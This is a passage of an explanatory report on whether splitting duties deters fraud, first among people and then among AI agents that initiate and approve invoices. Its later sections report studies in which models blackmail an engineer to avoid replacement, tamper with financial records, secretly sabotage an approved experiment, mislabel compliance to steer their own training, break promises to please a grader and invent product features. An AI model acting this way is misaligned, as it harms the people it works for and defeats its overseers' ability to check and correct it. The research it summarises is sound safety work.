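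A high share of frauds involving collusion could be a sign that splitting duties works. Suppose that without split duties, a group of companies would suffer 100 frauds by one person acting alone and 25 by several people colluding. If splitting duties stopped 75 of the lone frauds and none of the others, the total would fall from 125 to 50, while the share involving collusion would rise from 20% to 50%.

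ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and used 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. Choosing the largest case favours expensive frauds, which more often involve several people. The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that controls deterred. ACFE compares losses at organisations with and without each of 18 anti-fraud controls, but segregation of duties is not one of them.

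ACFE suggests that collusive frauds cost more partly because people working together can get past controls. Large frauds may also require more people, or senior people may both steal more and recruit accomplices more easily. The median loss was $475,000 when the main perpetrator was an owner or executive and $50,000 when it was an ordinary employee.

The loss figures cast doubt on the worked example's assumption that a thief who takes a partner has to accept half as much. Half the median loss for two perpetrators is $62,500, slightly more than the median for one, though this comparison is crude. Even if the clerk and the approver could each take 50,000, the expected value with a split would rise only from −92,000 to −80,000, so the risk that the approver will report matters far more than the division of the money.

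Nobody seems to know how large that risk is. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed nearly a quarter of the frauds. But the survey does not record how many of the employees who gave tips had been invited to join the fraud, or how many others had accepted an invitation. Employees are probably less likely to report fraud where there is no easy way to do it. Only 24% of the victim organizations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones.

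A thief may also try to avoid needing a colleague's help. Examiners said that 12% of perpetrators had been unwilling to share their duties or had shown other "control issues". They blamed a third of the frauds mainly on a lack of internal controls and another 19% on someone overriding existing controls. In many of these cases, duties may not have been effectively split.

### Two officials and one bribe

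Laboratory experiments can directly compare one decision-maker with two. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people in Munich play a bribery game. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units. The favour cost the official 4 units and took 24 from other participants or a charity. The same people played together for ten rounds.

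Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. If the members of a pair disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if that failed too, the honest choice won. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% with two, although the honest official's veto could not have increased corruption if each official had ignored the other. When the two officials had to share a single bribe, the bribers offered more, and the rate was 42%.

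Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out that doing the favour would bring more bribes in later rounds. The messages also showed that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the people who would lose money.

The result counts against relying on a second person's conscience, but the game leaves out much of what would worry a clerk considering fraud. Neither official could report the other. The bribe reached both at once, so neither had to risk suggesting a crime to the other. The 4-unit cost represented the risk of punishment, and adding a second official did not increase it for either.

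Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) added the second person on the briber's side of the deal, so two bribers had to agree before either could pay. This made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that whether partners could talk to each other might explain the conflicting results. Schikora let partners talk, as did Frank and colleagues in a study in China and Germany that also found no benefit from the four-eyes principle, but Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch did not. Horten, then a master's student, tested the idea with pairs of officials who both had to accept a bribe for it to go through, and let some pairs chat for 30 seconds first.

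| Horten's result | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted a bribe | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |

Without chat, both officials accepted 25% of the time, exactly the rate expected if each chose independently and accepted half the time (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). With chat, each official was about as willing as before, but their choices matched more often. A shared source document has a similar effect on honest mistakes. Horten's participants played for snacks, and the harm to society was a torn sheet of paper, so the exact percentages mean little outside the experiment.

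Even casual conversation can increase joint dishonesty, as Tønnesen and colleagues found in two experiments summarised in Aarhus University's *Communication increases collaborative corruption*. Krasteva (2025), in *What Do You Recommend?*, argues that honest teammates are more likely than dishonest ones to adjust to what they think the others do. A clerk and an approver who share an office talk every day, so experiments without communication probably overstate how well most real approval steps work.

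### Lying together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied dishonesty between partners when no one offered a bribe. One person rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second person saw that number, then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the two numbers matched, each person received that many euros; otherwise, neither was paid. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time on average. The 20 pairs in the main condition reported a match 81.5% of the time over 20 rounds. People who played both parts alone reported a match 55% of the time.

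The partners also seemed to influence each other. Five of the first players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Among the other 15 pairs, only five second players did the same. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that an obvious lie encourages the partner to lie by making it feel acceptable. If so, splitting a task may reduce the opportunity for fraud but make fraud easier to rationalise.

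Other evidence supports the finding but suggests the effect is weaker elsewhere. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Wouda and colleagues repeated the main condition and found a smaller effect. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people and found less joint dishonesty in the field than in the laboratory, and less when it harmed a third party. In Weisel and Shalvi's game, nobody could detect a lie and the researchers supplied the money, whereas an approver who helps a clerk steal leaves records and takes money from an employer.

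The approver's pay may also matter. When Weisel and Shalvi paid the second player a fixed one euro a round, reported matches fell to about 42%. Changing the first player's pay in the same way had a similar effect. A company can apply this by not tying an approver's bonus to the number or value of invoices they approve. That would not remove the problem, since 42% is more than twice the honest rate, and many second players were willing to lie for a stranger's benefit.

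## Whether a second AI agent catches the first one's mistakes

An approving agent can open every delivery note without getting bored, but it may misread the same invoices as the initiating agent. In measurements on pairs of leading AI models, the share of errors that mislead both models is often near half. This share is b in the shared-cause formula b + (1 − b)m, and it is probably higher for two copies of one model.

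### Why copies of a model fail on the same invoices

A model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers its developer adjusts during training. Two accounts running the same model use the same weights. If the model tends to read 03/04/2026 as 4 March, the initiating agent will enter the wrong date from a British supplier's invoice and the approving agent will accept it.

The company can also lead both agents to make the same mistake by giving them similar instructions and the same reference files. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which an agent passes a $45,000 consulting invoice. The written procedure it looks up treats invoices under $50,000 as routine, but the company's current policy requires the procurement department to review anything over $25,000. The supplier's record is also flagged for that review, but the agent ignores the flag because the procedure doesn't mention it. A second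 agent following the same procedure would probably pass the invoice too, even if it ran on another developer's model.

### What random sampling can change

Models generate text by choosing each word partly at random, so two copies of a model can give different answers about the same invoice. Suppose a model always gets 100 of the box manufacturer's 10,000 invoices wrong, and gets 1% of the others wrong by chance, for 199 errors in all. A second copy that redid the entries would get the same 100 invoices wrong, but only about one of the other 99. Comparing the two sets of entries would expose 98 errors and miss 101, and further copies would expose almost none of those 101.

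*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern when 15 models repeatedly made rough estimates of quantities. Each model had a typical error on each question, and the errors in its repeated answers varied around it almost independently, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. The typical errors were similar across models, with a correlation of about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values.

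Accounting work shows the same clustering. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models fill in workpapers, the spreadsheets where auditors record their tests and conclusions. Each model attempted each of 45 tasks eight times. The best one passed 69% of the time on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all eight attempts on about 5% of them (0.69⁸). It did so on 44%, so its failures must have clustered on particular tasks, where a second copy of the model would be likely to fail too.

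### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. A company that upgrades both its agents may therefore have fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them.

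Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose them too. The 60% figure also excludes questions that only one of the two models got wrong, which are the errors a second model could catch.

A correlation between errors takes those questions into account. If two models are each wrong with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability e² + ρe(1 − e). Dividing by e gives the chance that the second is wrong when the first is:

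chance that the second is also wrong = ρ + (1 − ρ)e

This is the shared-cause formula with b = ρ and m = e, so the error correlation can replace b when the two models are equally accurate.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation by asking models which of two responses to a prompt was better. With only two options, models that are both wrong necessarily agree. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers, were each right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors had been independent.

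Using a model from a different developer seems to reduce the overlap only a little. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports correlations of 0.46 between model families and 0.53 within them on a mix of general questions, and a smaller gap on harder ones.

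Weaker models' errors are more independent of those made by leading models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, while the leading models were right 89% of the time. Those figures imply that a small model would miss about 43% of a leading model's errors, only slightly fewer than the 48% that another leading model would miss. A small model would also dispute about a third of the leading model's correct answers, compared with about 6% for another leading model.

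Measurements also vary widely for the same pair of developers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models' responses on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between the scores of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, and an average correlation of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.74. Some of that difference may arise because forecasters all tend to miss a surprising event. A company can't assume that a figure from either study applies to its invoices.

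### Votes and vetoes

Adding more models does not always fix correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

An approval step is closer to a veto than a vote, since one objection can stop a payment. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. A company could therefore catch most errors by holding an invoice whenever any model objected. But it would also hold many correct invoices, and someone would have to work out which objections were right.

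Even vetoes can't catch every mistake, because there are some problems that every model gets wrong. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, compared with the roughly 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, but the result resembles the finding that factory inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing.

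### Reviewing an answer that is already there

An approving agent usually sees the initiating agent's entry. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems and estimated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept trying until a checker accepted its answer. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it was from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

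*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models are more lenient with their own errors than with other models' errors. Six small models answered questions about medical images. Each then judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation that didn't identify which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher than for other models' errors. At those ratios, a checker that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

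On average, these models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Hiding the first answer, as in an independent double check at a hospital, did not solve the problem. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier attempt, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. Larger models may do better, and reading a typed invoice is easier than reading a scan.

### The case for using the same model

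Other experiments suggest that a copy can be a good checker if it starts from a fresh context, a new conversation that contains only the work to be checked. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software fixes and rate how likely the fixes were to be correct, then compared the ratings with test results. In a fresh context, models rated a working fix above a failing one about 99% of the time. When they rated a fix in the same conversation where they had written it, the figure fell to between 89% and 92%. Merely telling a model that it had written the fix did not cause the bias.

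*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly found that models often corrected an error when the researchers presented it as someone else's but left the same error alone in their own output. It measured this "blind spot" at 41% for Claude Sonnet 4. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%, according to Song (2026) in *Cross-Context Review*.

Song's own experiment found less benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and separate sessions of the same model planted five errors in each. A review in a fresh context found 27% of the planted errors, and a review in the original conversation found 28%. The fresh review was clearly better only than a second review in the original conversation, which raised more false alarms.

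In a follow-up, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, added reviewers from other developers:

| Reviewers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, fresh context | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38–40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model | 20–24% |
| Opus 4.6 twice | 43% |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 57% |

The mixed pair beat two reviews by Opus but was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some or all of its advantage may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The pairs' results come from one run of each reviewer. With other runs, two Opus reviews found as little as 30% of the errors and the mixed pair as little as 45%. Software decided whether a reviewer had found an error, mostly from line numbers and keywords, and may have missed some correct findings.

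The experiment may also overstate Opus's ability to catch errors. Opus planted the errors deliberately, so it could recognise them as mistakes. Some of an initiating agent's real errors come from flaws in the model's knowledge, which a copy would share.

### Easier questions and different documents

An approving agent has an advantage if checking is easier than doing. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Checking helped less with factual questions, because a checker needs to know the same facts as the solver. In accounts payable, it is easy to check that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, but checking whether a new motor was correctly classified as a repair or an asset takes the same accounting knowledge as classifying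 it.

The wording of the check matters too. Jin and colleagues had a model identify the detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then asked the model about that detail in a new conversation that included neither answer. For an invoice, the approving agent might ask "How many boxes does the delivery note list?" instead of "Is this invoice correct?" Ordinary software could then compare the number with the entry.

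In the medical test, this method reversed 24% of the wrong acceptances but also 12% of the right ones, so it suits tasks where many answers are wrong. If the box manufacturer's approving agent had accepted 142 of 200 wrong invoices and all 9,800 correct ones, the extra check would, at those rates, catch another 34 errors and delay nearly 1,200 correct invoices. Counting boxes on a delivery note should produce fewer false alarms than interpreting a scan, but a company would need to test that.

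Giving the two agents different documents can help even when the model and the question stay the same. If the initiating agent reads a smudged invoice and the approving agent reads the warehouse's own count, the smudge can mislead only the first. *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams*, from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, describes agents that match thousands of invoices to purchase orders and receipts and leave the mismatches to an accountant. An invoice that agrees with a wrong purchase order would still get through.

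### Tests on financial records

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested AI checkers on the financial statements of 43 large US companies. Software changed one figure in some copies, and the models had to identify which statements were inconsistent. In nine of the 14 test runs, the model flagged between 95% and 100% of the unaltered statements. An approving agent that behaved like this would catch nearly every error, but it would also stop more than 9,300 of the box manufacturer's 9,800 correct invoices, and staff would soon learn to override it.

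The best-calibrated model caught 79% of the altered statements and raised no false alarms on the 43 clean ones. With so few clean statements, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%, which would mean wrongly flagging about 800 correct invoices a year.

A conventional program that checked 15 accounting relationships caught 53% of the errors with no false alarms. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement, because some of the added rules needed figures that the statements did not show. A program with a few reliable rules is still a useful second check on an AI agent, because the agent's misconceptions don't affect the program's rules. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) examined a different task, detecting anomalies in ledgers, and found that language models outperformed auditors' rule-based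 tests, which produced many false alarms.

Software chose Panda's errors at random, so they were not especially likely to mislead an AI checker. The best-calibrated model's 21% miss rate is therefore closer to m, the miss rate on errors without a shared cause, than to the overall miss rate a company should expect.

### The 10,000 invoices again

Suppose the initiating agent gets 200 of 10,000 invoices wrong, like the clerk in the earlier example. The table uses measured figures where they exist and assumptions elsewhere.

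| Approver | Shared errors (b) | Miss rate on the rest (m) | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the initiating agent | 70% (assumed) | 21% (Panda) | 153 |
| Leading model from another developer | 46% (Chen) | 21% (Panda) | 115 |
| Careful human | 20% (assumed) | 10% (Swain and Guttmann's estimate) | 56 |
| Hurried human | 20% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 120 |

The 70% for a copy gives an overall miss rate of 76%, between the 71% and 79% that Jin and colleagues measured in small models. The 20% for people is a guess, based loosely on the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites for human forecasters. Nobody seems to have measured how often an accounts clerk misses the same errors as a model.

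Song's results are a rough check on the first two rows. Opus missed 73% of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 60–62%. At those rates, they would miss about 146 and 122 of the 200. The agreement is partly luck, since Song tested code and tutorials rather than invoices.

The hurried human does no better than the second developer's model, so having a person approve invoices is little guarantee that errors will be caught. The initiating agent's accuracy also matters. If it got only 50 invoices wrong, a copy with the same miss rate would let 38 errors through, fewer than the careful human would miss out of 200 errors.

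### What an approving agent needs

The Australian research organisation Gradient Institute uses the term "monoculture collapse" for a failure in which agents built on the same or similar models all make the same mistake. Its *Scaling Sameness* points out that such a failure looks like success because every agent agrees. It recommends using differently trained models alongside rule-based checks and human review. *Agentic Separation of duties*, from the technology newsletter ctoadvisor, adds that agents with different job titles may still share a model, a retrieval system and permissions, and argues that they should also have different owners.

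Using a different model as the approving agent is worthwhile if it is about as accurate as the first, but leading models share so many errors that giving the approving agent different evidence may help more. In the example, replacing the copy with another developer's model cuts the number of errors that escape from 153 to 115. Giving the copy its own documents would cut it to 97 if that halved the share of errors it has in common with the initiating agent. A company can do both, and starting the approving agent in a fresh context costs almost nothing.

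The company also has to measure the result using errors that its initiating agent actually made. An approving agent with the detection rates in the table's first row would find 79% of randomly planted errors but only 24% of the errors made by a copy of itself. Khullar and colleagues similarly warn about judging AI monitors on fixed examples instead of the monitors' own work.

Collecting real errors is slow. If the initiating agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, people would have to recheck 1,000 invoices against independent records to find about 20 errors. That many is enough to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from 76%, but not 60% from 76%. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) offers a way to score such a test. It gives an AI reviewer 60 supplier invoices and measures what share of the faulty ones it flags, whether it flags sound ones, whether it names the right fault, and whether its explanation is specific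 enough for accounts staff to act on.

Finally, someone has to resolve the approving agent's objections. If a rejected invoice keeps going back to the initiating agent until the approving agent accepts it, the initiating agent may just produce an error that looks acceptable. When Jin and colleagues ran a similar loop for five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the checker. An objection is more useful if it goes to a person who can phone the supplier or count the boxes.

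## Whether penalties and inducements change what AI agents do

An approving agent deters false invoices only if the initiating agent submits fewer of them because it expects to be caught. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) says that an AI agent has "nothing to gain or lose", and *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) says that AI systems do not respond to emotional or financial stress. If these claims are right, threatening an agent with punishment should have no effect.

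Penalties can deter an AI agent that feels no fear, as long as it behaves differently when the consequences change. A clerk who calmly calculates that stealing isn't worth the risk is as honest in practice as one who is terrified of prison.

A company can state a consequence in the agent's prompt, the text the agent reads before starting work. For example, the prompt might say that the company will shut down any agent that posts a false invoice. The company can also deduct points during the work from a score that the agent sees before its next invoice. The model's developer can apply consequences earlier, in training. A person or program called a grader scores the model's attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

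Training can make a model more honest without deterring it, because the model doesn't have to anticipate a reward or penalty. This is more like teaching a clerk good habits than threatening to dismiss one. But a model can also learn to predict what its grader will reward, and then its honesty depends on that prediction.

### The fraud triangle applied to an agent

An agent usually has an objective, which can take the place of the financial pressure felt by a person in debt. In one experiment below, agents told to maximise profit divided a market between them. In another, agents competing for sales invented product features. Suppose the box manufacturer tells its initiating agent to clear every invoice by Friday, and a delivery note is missing. The quickest way to meet the target is to make one up. If the agent does this, the company has a forged document in its records, even though the agent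 gained nothing personally.

The concept of opportunity applies easily to AI agents because it depends largely on permissions, and an agent's account, like a clerk's, can have too many.

Agents also write what looks like rationalisation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge whether another model, which had refused a task on ethical grounds, had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was no. One judge admitted this but reasoned that the "real answer" was yes, because the model had followed its developer's guidelines. This reads like an employee's excuse, although an agent's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer.

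Zweers and colleagues apply the three conditions to the organisation instead of the agent. Pressure might be a target that leads a lender to set up its AI system to pass risky applicants as safe. Opportunity arises when nobody is responsible for checking the system's output, and rationalisation when staff describe the deception as optimising performance. To these, Zweers and colleagues add technical opacity, meaning that people cannot see or explain how the system reached its result. They call the four conditions the AI-Fraud Diamond. (The fraud diamond of 2004 added capability instead.)

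In Zweers and colleagues' main example, billing software at a healthcare provider learns that recording more serious diagnoses brings faster approval and higher payments. It starts to favour those diagnoses, and the provider overcharges although nobody told the software to do this. They call this algorithmic fraud. Auditors define fraud by intent, so they would class overbilling that nobody intended or knew about as an error, however much the provider gained. The example still shows that a system can produce something very like fraud when there is no person to deter.

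Zweers and colleagues interviewed four auditors about the model. Two thought opacity was just another form of opportunity, since people can more easily act unnoticed in a system nobody understands. Opacity is a smaller problem for an approver than for someone auditing the model itself, because an approver can compare an invoice with the warehouse's count without knowing why the initiating agent entered the invoice.

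### Offering an agent a promotion

Wang tested whether career inducements would sway AI agents. Twelve model set-ups played a senior associate at an audit firm who had to estimate how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for items such as bad debts. In one case, the manufacturer had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After the agent gave its estimate, it received a message saying that either the partner in charge of the audit or the client's chief financial officer (CFO) considered the figure too high or too low. The message gave no reason.

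Some messages hinted at a reward. The partner said promotions were coming up and the agent was the front runner, or the CFO said the client would be hiring and had been impressed by the agent's work. Other messages added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as a new meeting time. The whole experiment included 9,050 challenges.

The hints had the opposite effect to a successful bribe. Compared with the irrelevant sentence, they reduced the movement in the requested direction by 5.8% of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's. They also raised the share of agents that escalated the matter to a manager or partner by 41 percentage points, and the share that mentioned a threat to independence or a similar concern by 59 points. The results for four of the models show how much the type of hint mattered:

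| Model | Promotion hint: named a threat | Promotion hint: escalated | Job hint: named a threat | Job hint: escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 19% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4% | 0% | 89% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 42% | 60% | 58% | 43% |

The accountancy profession's ethics code lists employment with a client as a threat to independence, but not promotion within the firm. The models' responses probably reflected similar situations in their training rather than a calculation about the reward. Both hints also praised the agent, and an earlier message that praised its work without offering anything made agents less likely to change their estimates. In most of the models, Wang could not separate the inducement's effect on the estimates from that of the praise.

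The agent could never have received the promotion either, so the experiment is weak evidence about how agents respond to inducements they could use. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs things they want that cost little, and withholding them when developers notice dangerous behaviour. To deter an agent this way, a company would have to know what the agent wants.

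Disagreement from a superior swayed some agents more than any inducement did. When the partner called the estimate too high, with no hint attached, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed it in 75% of trials. It changed the estimate in every trial when the partner called it too low. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% and 8% of trials, respectively. A manager might therefore persuade some approving agents to pass a doubtful invoice without paying or threatening anyone.

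The escalations could still deter people. In the earlier calculation for a dishonest clerk, the risk that the approver would report the clerk mattered most. An approving agent that reports nearly every improper offer is dangerous to approach, whether or not the offer influences the agent.

### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in a simulated market. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products. In every round, they chose how much of each to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. Their prompts told them to maximise long-run profit. The firms could not communicate directly, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in a different product.

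Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 games under each of three arrangements, using three models alone and in mixed pairs. In the first, no rule prohibited dividing the market. In the second, the prompt prohibited it and warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions. In the third, software checked for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and occasionally a suspension.

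| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The number of severe cases in 90 games changed by only five under the written ban, which could easily be chance. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, collusion was worse on average with the ban than without it.

The fines did not have to frighten the agents, because they reduced the profit that the agents had orders to maximise. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give this condition for deterrence:

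p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that collusion triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brought in an extra 300 a round and a sanction cost 1,000, the chance of triggering it would have to be at least 30% to offset the gain.

The experiment does not show that the threat alone was enough. The software imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 games included at least one warning, fine or other enforcement action. Many agents therefore probably changed course only after a penalty. The sanction notices also advised the firms to diversify across products. Because no agents received that advice without the sanctions, some of the improvement may be due to the repeated, specific instructions.

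### When a penalty is not enough

A penalty can fail to change what an agent does even when it reduces what the agent is trying to increase. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents act as online merchants selling similar products. Each agent saw some of a product's true features and wrote a listing to attract buyers. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features that agents added were false, even when the agents had instructions to be honest.

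The simulated platform could not check the listings, so it used customer complaints to set a penalty:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the rate of complaints, and τ is slightly above the rate an honest seller would get from mistaken customers, so honest sellers are not penalized. The seller's current reputation is r, while c and λ set the severity of the penalty. Each excess complaint brings a trusted seller a larger penalty because buyers examine its claims less closely and fewer of those it misleads complain. The penalty lowers the seller's reputation, which reduces its sales.

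The penalty alone barely changed the listings. Fabrication dropped sharply only when the researchers also inserted a short note each time the merchant's reputation fell. The note, which did not mention honesty, told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything it had done that might have reduced them.

When the merchant kept the lesson in memory, the penalty and the note together cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two, compared with a neutral note and no penalty. Without the memory, merchants went back to inventing features once their reputations recovered.

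Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But merchants received the note about reputation only when they had just lost some, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of a hint that they had done something wrong.

Explaining the penalty in the prompt worked less well. Merchants often wrote about correcting their behaviour, but about half the features they added were still false. At the box manufacturer, an agent with a falling score might carry on as before unless something prompted it to look for the cause.

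### Goals that a model learns in training

Training can give a model an aim that appears nowhere in its prompt. A reward-seeking model does what it predicts its grader will reward, even if its developer or user wants something else. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards good work, the model behaves identically to one that aims to do the job properly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies each of early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents which said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. They used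 training documents because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

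The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports the same pattern in a test closer to accounting, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

Expected consequences can therefore have a large effect on what a model does, whether or not it feels anything. The late version usually kept its promise when it expected that honesty would be rewarded. But a similar agent might complete the paperwork by any means available if it concluded that the approving agent checked only for completeness. Released models also go through safety training, which may weaken the effect.

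Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward on the current episode. For an accounts agent, an episode might be a single batch of invoices. A reward-seeking accounts agent would have little reason to care about a threat to retire it next month, but it might respond to a check at the end of the batch.

### Blackmail, falsified records and biased judges

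Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" raised the possibility that agents would act to protect themselves. In its best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail him. Anthropic tested 16 models and found the problem in other companies' models too, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment*. If an agent resists replacement, threatening to replace it might deter fraud, but could also give it a reason to hide its mistakes.

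Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in Claude's safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of conversations, with little tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. It behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. On this explanation, the blackmail looks more like playing a familiar role than fear of being shut down.

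Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misaligned behaviour without threatening the model with a penalty. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%.

Later models still did harmful things in simulations. Lynch and colleagues had an agent help a founder close down his company. The founder's requests included removing a $35,000 payment to himself from the records. In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. The agents that helped with the fraud had nothing to gain from it, as the motive was the founder's.

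In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its team had approved and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, so it needed to "intervene subtly". The prospect of detection led this agent to hide its sabotage, whereas a company would want that prospect to prevent the sabotage.

An approving agent is a kind of judge. Lynch and colleagues had AI judges decide whether another model had followed its operator's instructions, and found that the judges sometimes changed their verdicts according to the consequences. When told that the developer would train future models against behaviour labelled non-compliant, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. The rate fell to 3.3% when it was told that the developer would train against behaviour labelled compliant, although the correct label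 was the same.

The refusals concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems, which Claude models often treat as moral questions. They are unlikely to react the same way to routine invoices. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced failures, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so these rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

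### The fraud calculation with no penalty

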